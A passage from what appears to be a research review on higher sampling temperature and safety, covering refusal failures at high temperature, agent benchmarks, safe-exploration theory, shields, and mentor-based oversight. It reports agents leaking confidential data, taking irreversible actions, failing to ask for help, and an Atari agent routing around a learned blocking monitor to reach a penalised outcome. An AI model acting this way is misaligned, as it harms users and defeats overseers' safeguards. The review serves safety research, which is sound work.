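Safety tests often run each prompt once at T = 0, which is weak evidence of how a system behaves when it raises its temperature because conditions seem novel. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of five seeds 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. With three answers, agreement at T = 1 rose to 94.8%. Developers of adaptive systems would therefore need to test refusals at the highest temperature the trigger can set, with several samples per prompt.

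A small test can find no failures even when the risk is considerable. If a model fails to refuse a harmful request 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 independent samples will contain no failures. A user who makes the request ten times has a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. For GPT-OSS-20B at T = 0, Broadwater estimates 1,262 failures per 100,000 requests if only harmful answers count, and 7,821 if garbled answers and other failures to refuse count too. A garbled answer is a reliability problem, but it doesn't give anyone dangerous help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that evaluations can overstate harm when they count incoherent answers as successful jailbreaks. The distinction matters most at high temperatures, where many models produce more garbled text.

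### Larger models, agents and unfamiliar requests

There is little direct evidence on larger models. GPT-4o's failure rate barely changed in Broadwater's test, but that test stopped at T = 0.8. Size alone doesn't seem to protect refusals, since the largest model that Howard and colleagues tested kept the fewest refusals at T = 2. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on many of the newest commercial models, because customers can no longer set their temperature.

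Frontier models still behave differently from run to run when they work as agents. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 110 legitimate office tasks that left room for a harmful mistake, such as revealing confidential information in a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek avoided harm at least once on 51.8% of tasks, so its behaviour varied between attempts on 42.7%.

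The researchers wrote the first tasks to trip up an earlier model, so these rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary office work. They also didn't vary the temperature, and the tasks called for discretion more than refusal. Still, the results make it doubtful that a more capable model will behave the same way each time it is sampled. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents and found that some unsafe outcomes appeared only after several safe steps in the same run.

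Using tools can itself weaken refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), five proprietary models that handle both images and text failed to refuse about 4 percentage points more often when they used tools. What the tools returned made no difference. Extended reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), four sizes of Qwen3 all gave more unsafe answers with reasoning switched on, although the increase was clear only in the three smallest. Tests of short answers without tools or reasoning may therefore underestimate how often an agent fails to refuse harmful requests at a high temperature.

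None of these studies deliberately tested harmful prompts unlike the model's training data, so the effect under novel conditions remains unmeasured. It could be larger, because a model may give refusal a lower probability when it has seen few similar requests. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and its first token determines which. If it refuses a familiar request with probability 0.99 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.90 at T = 1, doubling the temperature lowers those probabilities by about 8 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

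Extra randomness could also make refusals more likely. If the model refuses with a probability of only 0.30, doubling the temperature raises that to 0.40, because flattening the distribution raises the probability of the less likely option. This would prevent some harmful answers, but the model would still comply more often than not.

Refusal-gated decoding may also work less well on unfamiliar requests, because its list contains refusal openings the model used during calibration. If someone makes a harmful request in Welsh and the model begins to refuse in Welsh, a list of English openings won't match the refusal. The software would then discard it and sample a new answer at the high temperature.

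## Random exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that keeps choosing actions at random will eventually try every action available to it, including any that cannot be undone. Raising the temperature makes this happen sooner, often by a large factor, because rare actions gain the most probability and the agent samples again at every step. Several methods make exploration safer, but each requires some advance knowledge of the danger, which may be missing or out of date under novel conditions.

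### Ergodicity

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In such an environment, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. They write that almost all exploration methods assume ergodicity, and that researchers present this as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

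The assumption is convenient because it lets an algorithm explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a policy that gives every action some probability will visit every state of an ergodic environment in the long run. Softmax sampling without truncation gives every action some probability at any temperature above zero. If the environment contains a trap, the same randomness will eventually lead the agent into it, and the agent will never reach the rest of the environment.

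Most physical systems can break, so they aren't ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which can't recover by itself after a crash. A person learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and keeps it low enough to land safely if switched off. Mistakes are less serious in the games where ExpGen did well, because an agent that dies starts another level.

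Permanent losses also make averages misleading. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better because it averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route.

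But a robot on the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning points.

### A rare action over a hundred steps

Suppose an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with probability 0.999 and a ruinous one with probability 0.001. At temperature T = 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the ruinous action's probability to about 0.031. If p is the probability of the ruinous action at each step, the chance that the agent takes it at least once in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

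| Setting | Chance per step | Chance within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| T = 2 on 5 steps, T = 1 on the other 95 | 3.1% or 0.1% | 22% |
| T = 2 throughout | 3.1% | 96% |
| T = 2, with a block that misses one attempt in ten | 0.31% | 26% |
| T = 2, with a block that never misses | 0 | 0 |

The second row is closest to the proposal, because a trigger would raise the temperature only some of the time. Five high-temperature steps more than double the risk of the whole run. The block in the fourth row stops 90% of attempts, but the run is still riskier than one at T = 1 with no block.

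The exact figures depend on how many safe actions there are. If nine safe actions split the 0.999 probability equally, the ruinous action's probability at T = 2 is about 1%, and the chance of taking it within 100 steps is 65% instead of 96%.

Truncation can work as well as a perfect block in the two-action example. At T = 2, the ruinous action is about 3% as likely as the safe one, so min-p with a 5% threshold removes it. At T = 3, the ruinous action is 10% as likely, so min-p keeps it unless the software truncates before applying the temperature.

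Truncation also fails if the model doesn't identify the action as ruinous. In an unfamiliar situation, it might give that action a probability of 0.2, and no ordinary threshold would remove it. Truncation is also less dependable when the probability is spread over many actions. With 50 safe actions at about 2% each, a ruinous action at 0.1% is 5% as likely as the top one at T = 1, and 22% as likely at T = 2. Models often have spread-out distributions on unfamiliar inputs, so truncation is least dependable where the proposal would raise the temperature.

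Language models add another difficulty because they generate actions token by token. Suppose a destructive command differs from the intended one at three tokens, and at each of them the destructive token has probability 0.1 and the intended token 0.9. The destructive command has a probability of only 0.001, but each of the three tokens is 11% as likely as the intended one, so min-p sampling with a 5% threshold keeps them all. At T = 2, the probability of each destructive token rises to 0.25 and that of the command to about 1.6%. An agent that writes such a command at each of 100 steps has a 79% chance of issuing the destructive version at least once.

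Truncation removes options that the model ranks low, so even when it prevents a ruinous action, it also removes any unlikely action that would have solved the problem. Blocking a specific harmful action leaves the other unlikely options available.

### Why a perfect learner must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent can't escape this problem, however cleverly it explores, if it becomes optimal in every computable environment. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities.

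Such an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent's value in an environment is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time. Both values are calculated from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

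The theorem also assumes that no course of action can bring the agent's value close to 1 in its real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Reaching such a value would require near-maximal rewards forever, so the assumption still allows occasional perfect rewards.

Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when there is no longer a recurring, recognisable situation in which a particular course of action would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

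The paper's title refers to the agent's own destruction. Either something destroys the agent or the agent loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They accept that the word would be odd for a chess program, which never had that ability. But an advanced agent acting in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of its capacity to act.

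The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent tries a certain course of action nine times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that a tenth try would bring maximal rewards forever.
3. The agent never makes the tenth try, so its experience is the same in both environments and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, the agent passes up a value of 1 each time the situation recurs, while its own value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't optimal in that environment, which contradicts the starting point.

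The agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent on each try, the agent's chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, that chance is below 1% after 500 tries. An annealing search escapes from poor solutions in much the same way, because it keeps getting chances to leave them.

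Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose average gap tends to zero. Three well-known agent designs for general environments explore in ways that lead to destruction or incapacitation, even if the No Heaven Assumption is false.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing at first, but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step. If an agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it concludes that there is a 99% chance the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the safe action. It may miss a better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the danger of exploring. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration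 to a trusted mentor.

The theorem barely applies to a modest rise in temperature during a finite deployment. It describes what happens in the limit and gives no rate, so an operator can't use it to estimate the risk in the first hundred steps or the first billion. It also covers only agents with a guarantee that ordinary random exploration doesn't provide. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring at random with probability 1/t at step t can miss features of its environment that appear less and less often. A language model that runs at T = 1.5 for a few outputs is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions.

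The risk to such a model accumulates over the hundred steps. If a ruinous action has the same nonzero probability at every step, the agent will eventually take it even at T = 1. In the two-action example, the higher temperature shortens the average wait from 1,000 steps to about 33.

### Limits on expected cost

Researchers have developed several ways to restrict exploration so that an agent can learn without causing serious harm. Four common ones need different things from the designer:

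| Method | What it does | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | Trains the agent to keep average harm below a limit | A cost for every kind of harm, and training conditions like those in use |
| SafeOpt | Tries only settings that earlier results imply are safe | A safe starting point, and a bound on how sharply results can change |
| Shield | Blocks or discourages dangerous actions | A definition of danger, and a model of what actions lead to |
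| Danger predictor | Penalises states that resemble the run-up to earlier disasters | Examples of disasters, and a way to recognise them |

The first method gives each harmful outcome a cost, just as ordinary reinforcement learning gives each good outcome a reward. The agent then learns a policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d

where Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit.

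Because the limit applies to an average, it can permit rare disasters. If erasing a database carries a 1,000-point penalty and the limit is an average of 1 point per run, an agent that erases the database in one run in a thousand stays within the limit.

The average also refers to the training environment. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight such algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. They trained each policy to recommend insulin and meals for one patient, then tested it on others whose bodies absorbed and used insulin differently. The targets were blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a score below 5 on a risk index that gives extra weight to dangerous extremes.

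Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on their training patients, but none met either target on the new ones. Time in range for CPO, a widely used algorithm, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. Training on more patients would probably have reduced the drop, and the tests also lasted seven simulated days, while training lasted one. Still, the new patients had the same disease and the policies could take the same actions, so the novelty was mild.

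### Starting from a known safe region

SafeOpt is a family of algorithms for tuning a system while it runs, such as the controller of a machine that a bad setting could damage. It starts from settings that engineers already consider safe. After each trial it updates a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted performance μ and an uncertainty σ. It treats a setting as safe only if

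μ − βσ ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable performance and β controls how cautious the algorithm is. As results come in, the uncertainty near the tested settings shrinks and the safe region can grow.

The proof of safety needs a correct value of β, which in turn depends on a bound on how irregular the unknown performance function is, expressed as a mathematical norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of three versions of the same test problem:

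| Version | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| β = 2, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| β from the theory, with the correct norm | 0 |
| β from the theory, with too small a norm | 1,338 |

The guarantee allowed at most about 100 unsafe runs. The correct version stayed well within that limit, and the other two far exceeded it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive the norm from what they usually know about a system. Choosing a very large value to be safe can stop the algorithm from exploring, because every new setting then counts as too uncertain. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating the norm from data instead and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

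Fiedler and colleagues recommend relying on two quantities that engineers can often bound: the measurement error and how quickly performance can change between settings. Suppose a setting scores 8, the lowest acceptable score is 5, the measurement may be off by up to 0.5, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between settings. Then every setting within (8 − 0.5 − 5)/2 = 1.25 units is safe to try.

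This kind of reasoning suits valve openings and motor speeds much better than a language model's commands. Adding one character to a file path can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one, so there is no useful limit on how much a small change to a command can change its effect.

SafeOpt also isn't designed to make a large jump when an agent is stuck. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that SafeOpt can reach only solutions connected to the starting region by a series of safe steps. If the starting region is poor and the settings are cautious, SafeOpt may settle on the best option nearby.

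A designer who knows how conditions have shifted can correct for the shift. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) covers the case of a new treatment that must not do much worse than standard care. The method uses data from earlier patients to estimate how each new patient would have fared under standard care, and falls back on standard care as a safe option. If the earlier data came from a hospital with younger patients than the new ones, the method gives more weight to the older people in those data.

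In tests on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, violations stayed below the chosen rate. When the weights were wrong, the guarantee weakened in proportion to the error. The designer must also observe the new population before calculating the weights. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the rate of violations isn't enough for most high-risk uses. A rate of 1% allows ten violations in 1,000 patients, and a death counts the same as a headache.

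### Shields

A shield checks an agent's proposed actions at runtime and, in the usual design, overrides only those that would break a safety rule. This requires a model of the actions' effects. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the assumption that this model is fixed and correct as a key limitation of existing shields.

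Shields work well with a good model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Agents with a shield set to a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1% fell in only a few times. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

A shield can also learn its model from experience, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in 21 configurations with 100 runs each. In most test environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations as one that had the true model from the start.

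The risk is trusting a model based on little data. Suppose a robot has crossed an icy path 20 times without slipping. The best single estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, but if the true chance were 14%, it would still make 20 crossings without slipping about 5% of the time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields built on single estimates can violate safety. Its method instead learns a set of possible models, so that its safety guarantee holds with high confidence.

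Kwon and colleagues tested a shield on unfamiliar patients in a diabetes simulator. For each of the policy's most probable actions, the shield predicts the patient's blood glucose and penalises actions that would take it too low or too high. With the CPO algorithm, the shield reduced the time that patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps spent outside the healthy range from 18.5% to 5.0%. It made almost no difference to an algorithm that had never learned the task, because the shield adjusts the probabilities the policy supplies.

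A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It gave large insulin doses for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low, then recommended food to correct that, causing large swings. Kwon and colleagues switch off the predictive shield's predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small measurement errors in that range made it overreact. They also warn that an unannounced meal could invalidate its forecasts.

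This shield usually lowers a risky action's score by a finite amount instead of removing the action, so a later rise in temperature would weaken it. Suppose a penalty makes the ruinous action in the two-action example 1,000 times less likely, lowering its probability to one in a million per step. The chance of taking it within 100 steps is then about 0.01%. If the software raises the temperature to 2 after applying the penalty, the probability returns to about one in a thousand per step and the chance within 100 steps rises to about 10%, the same as with no shield at temperature 1. A complete block would still work, because a probability of zero stays zero at every temperature.

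In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues test a shield that checks a robot's possible actions for safety before choosing one at random. The shield estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements and predicts where several candidate actions would lead. It discards those that don't leave enough room for prediction error, then picks at random among the safest that remain. The researchers trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass and two other physical parameters set between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles.

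This, together with a change to the training objective, kept violations low and scores high across all the tasks. The full check was needed on only 7% to 29% of steps. The designers had to supply 1,000 recorded episodes and a formula for what counts as unsafe. They warn of "false confidence" if the recorded data cover extreme conditions poorly.

### Learned danger predictors

When a designer can't specify a danger, an agent may be able to learn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents trained with DQN kept repeating fatal mistakes. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of that disaster become rare in its training data, and the agent forgets what it learned.

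The proposed remedy is a second network that predicts how likely each state is to lead to disaster within a set number of steps. After every disaster, the program labels the states just before it as dangerous and stores them permanently. The agent then learns from its ordinary reward minus a penalty proportional to the predicted danger.

In a simple game about climbing a hill without falling off the edge, all the agents with a danger predictor stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary agents continued to die periodically. Results varied in two more complex games. In Asteroids, agents with the predictor died less often and scored higher. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died at about the same rate, possibly because the extra points were worth the lost lives.

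The predictor's range also matters. In a pole-balancing task, a predictor that covered only the next five steps sometimes gave its warning too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps.

This method prevents an agent from repeating a disaster, but it does not prevent the first one. Fourteen runs of a game do no harm, but if an agent erases a company's only customer database, the company gains little from the agent learning not to do it again. Someone also has to recognise each disaster afterwards, which is harder for a slow leak of private data than for a lost life in a game.

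A predictor trained on past disasters is also unreliable in unfamiliar states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a learned safety filter started in such a state may produce random or overconfident actions and can make a dangerous situation worse. The paper's system therefore stops the robot if the filter can't keep uncertainty below a threshold.

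### When exploration can be made safe

Dangers that engineers can name in advance are the easiest to prevent. If an agent must never delete backups or pay an unknown account, engineers can withhold the necessary permissions, which works at any temperature and whatever the model writes. But Moldovan and Abbeel show that making individual states or actions unavailable isn't always enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. For example, one small refund is harmless, but a thousand could empty an account, so engineers have to limit the total refunded.

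If engineers don't know what the danger is, they may be able to find it in a simulation, where disasters have no lasting effect. As with refusals, they would need to test at the highest temperature the trigger can set and run many trials. To be 95% confident that disasters happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without one. Even then, the result doesn't cover hazards that the simulator leaves out. The simulation must also be isolated from real systems; the testers in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents wrongly believed that theirs was.

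The remaining possibility is to explore only places the agent can get back from. Moldovan and Abbeel require that whenever exploration ends, the agent can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Finding exactly which policies meet this requirement is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check, which may rule out some safe exploration.

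They add that an action is safely reversible only if the agent knows how to undo it. Suppose an agent changes a database, and one of two repair scripts would restore it while the other would destroy it. If the agent can't tell which is which, the change isn't safely reversible. An operator can avoid the problem by having the agent experiment on a copy of the database, but this doesn't help with an email that the agent has already sent.

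## Asking for help or acting cautiously instead

A system that detects novel conditions can ask someone what to do, decline to act, or take an action already known to be safe. In theory, an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can become nearly as safe as the mentor it asks, while asking less and less often. But human supervision takes a lot of time, and language model agents often fail to ask or stop when they should.

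### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't recover from a catastrophe. At each step it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor considers right. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

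Because the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step multiply, a small average error per step isn't enough. An agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. The agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore has to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows. The share of steps on which it asks for help must also shrink toward zero.

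The agent can't ask about every input, so it has to apply what it learned from one input to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works, which they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe on input x, m(x) is the mentor's action on that input, and L is a constant. If L is 0.5, copying the mentor's action from an input 0.02 away changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 1 percentage point. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by Plaut and colleagues, gives the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps just above 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the agent represents the two X-rays as far apart.

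Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization isn't enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of inputs that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

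Suppose the inputs range from 0 to 1 and are divided into 10,000 sections, and L is 1. A wrong action then has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong on 45% of the million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. More precisely, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent then works as follows:

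1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and draws one at random according to the weights.
2. At random moments it asks the mentor, then lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. Before acting, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.
4. If it finds no input similar enough, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

This agent acts on a random draw only in situations close to ones the mentor has already covered. Raising the temperature under novel conditions would add randomness in the situations where this agent would ask the mentor for help.

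### How often the agent has to ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, and whose actions affect the situations they meet later. In its example of the difficulty, an agent has to choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help.

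Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that falls into a trap therefore gets no credit for doing its best there. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink to zero. The share shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out the constants, that gives:

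| Dimensions | Share after a million steps | Share after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The guaranteed share falls slowly in these figures, but a real agent might need to ask less. The guarantee is weak when there are many dimensions because the agent may need an answer near every situation it could meet, and the number of separate neighbourhoods grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

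The proof also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect trigger. And the agent can only become about as safe as its mentor. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if there is no mentor for it who is almost always safe.

### Asking more when there is more to learn

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who picks the action, and otherwise takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

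The agent hands over to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In a simple problem with two options that give random rewards, the information it expects from trying an option once more is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of tries so far. It therefore expects to learn about ten times as much from another try of an option it has tried 10 times as from one it has tried 100 times. Raising the temperature adds randomness without accounting for this difference.

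Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that its probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero, and that its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher on average than the mentor. It also beat three agents that kept exploring on their own until they fell into traps.

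Only Mentee's exploration is safe, however. It can still walk into a trap if it wrongly believes that the way is clear.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious even when it acts on its own beliefs. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

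For example, an agent might give model X a probability of 90%, model Y 7% and model Z 3%. A bold action is worth 0.8 in X and Y but 0 in Z, while a cautious action is worth 0.5 in all three. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only X and Y and takes the bold action. With β at 0.98, it also considers Z and takes the cautious action, although the bold action is worth 0.776 on average.

The agent asks its mentor for help when every action is worth nothing in the worst case. It may also ask when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's pessimistic estimate. As with Mentee, the probability of asking falls to zero, and the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

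The main safety result is that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, although the mentor might. The event only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The designer doesn't have to define it or even know that it is dangerous.

The proof reverses Cohen and colleagues' destruction theorem by replacing an untried action that might bring maximal rewards forever with an event that has never happened and might bring zero reward forever. Experience can't rule out that outcome until the event happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers it possible, so the agent's worst-case value for any action that causes the event is zero.

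This protection makes the agent avoid helpful new events as well as harmful ones, so it would be as reluctant to try a new cure as a new poison. The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened, for instance if the mentor deletes a backup. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent can be computed in practice only with very simple sets of models.

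### Human blocking in Atari games

A mentor can also watch an agent and block its dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues warn that a person who would never carry out a complicated dangerous plan may not recognise one when an agent begins it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested blocking in three Atari games whose dangers are easy to foresee. In Road Runner, for example, the agent had to avoid losing a life on the first level.

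A person watched each agent play Pong, Space Invaders or Road Runner for about four and a half hours, replacing its catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalising it for trying them. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

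Road Runner was harder because the agent could collect more points by losing a life at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early version of the blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen, which looked different from most of the training examples, until the Coyote killed it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained network cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

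Saunders and colleagues also measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action, which they defined as moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The table gives attempts per game.

| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Only the agent that sampled its actions made any attempts when learning was switched off, as it is in most deployed models. When learning was on, the deterministic agent made more attempts than the sampling agent, so removing randomness doesn't protect an agent that can forget what it learned.

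The labour needed for this kind of oversight is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempts the blocking network needs as examples. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about 4.4 hours. A well-trained agent attempts a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations, which would raise the total to about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game with many ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

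As the agent becomes safer, it attempts fewer catastrophes, so the person overseeing it must watch for longer to see each example. One suggested remedy is to use agents that explore aggressively, so that the person sees many attempted catastrophes early on. Extra randomness could serve this purpose, but only while someone reliably blocks every dangerous attempt.

### Asking when stuck

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) reduce the need for human supervision by having the agent decide when to call a person. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise states the agent can't recover from by itself, such as when a simulated robot arm has dropped a peg off the table. When the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck, the agent asks for a reset.

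The person also labels which earlier states were recoverable, but doesn't have to check them all. Every state after an irrecoverable one is irrecoverable too, so the person can check the middle of the recording, discard half, and repeat. Finding the first irrecoverable state in 100,000 steps takes about 17 checks. In a maze task, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states.

On the object-handling tasks, the agents asked for roughly 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed. A simulated running robot needed about 750. These agents ask for help after something has gone wrong, so the method suits mistakes that can be undone, such as dropping a peg, but not permanent ones, such as deleting a database. PAINT also penalises states it classifies as irrecoverable, so the agent learns to avoid them.

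The classifier can be too cautious. In the maze, it marked every area off the path to the goal as irrecoverable, although the agent could have returned from some of them. This happened to help because the agent wasted less time in those areas, but it would hinder the agent if the goal later moved to one of them.

### Language models that should ask or stop

Language model agents can ask for help whenever a user is present, but they often don't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a 2026 test of help-seeking, leaves out information that agents need for their tasks. Leading models succeeded on 75% to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, but on 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing.

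If an agent asks about everything, answering its questions could take a person longer than doing the work. The benchmark therefore also scores how many of an agent's questions were necessary. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to score well on this measure improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of tasks.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

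| | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
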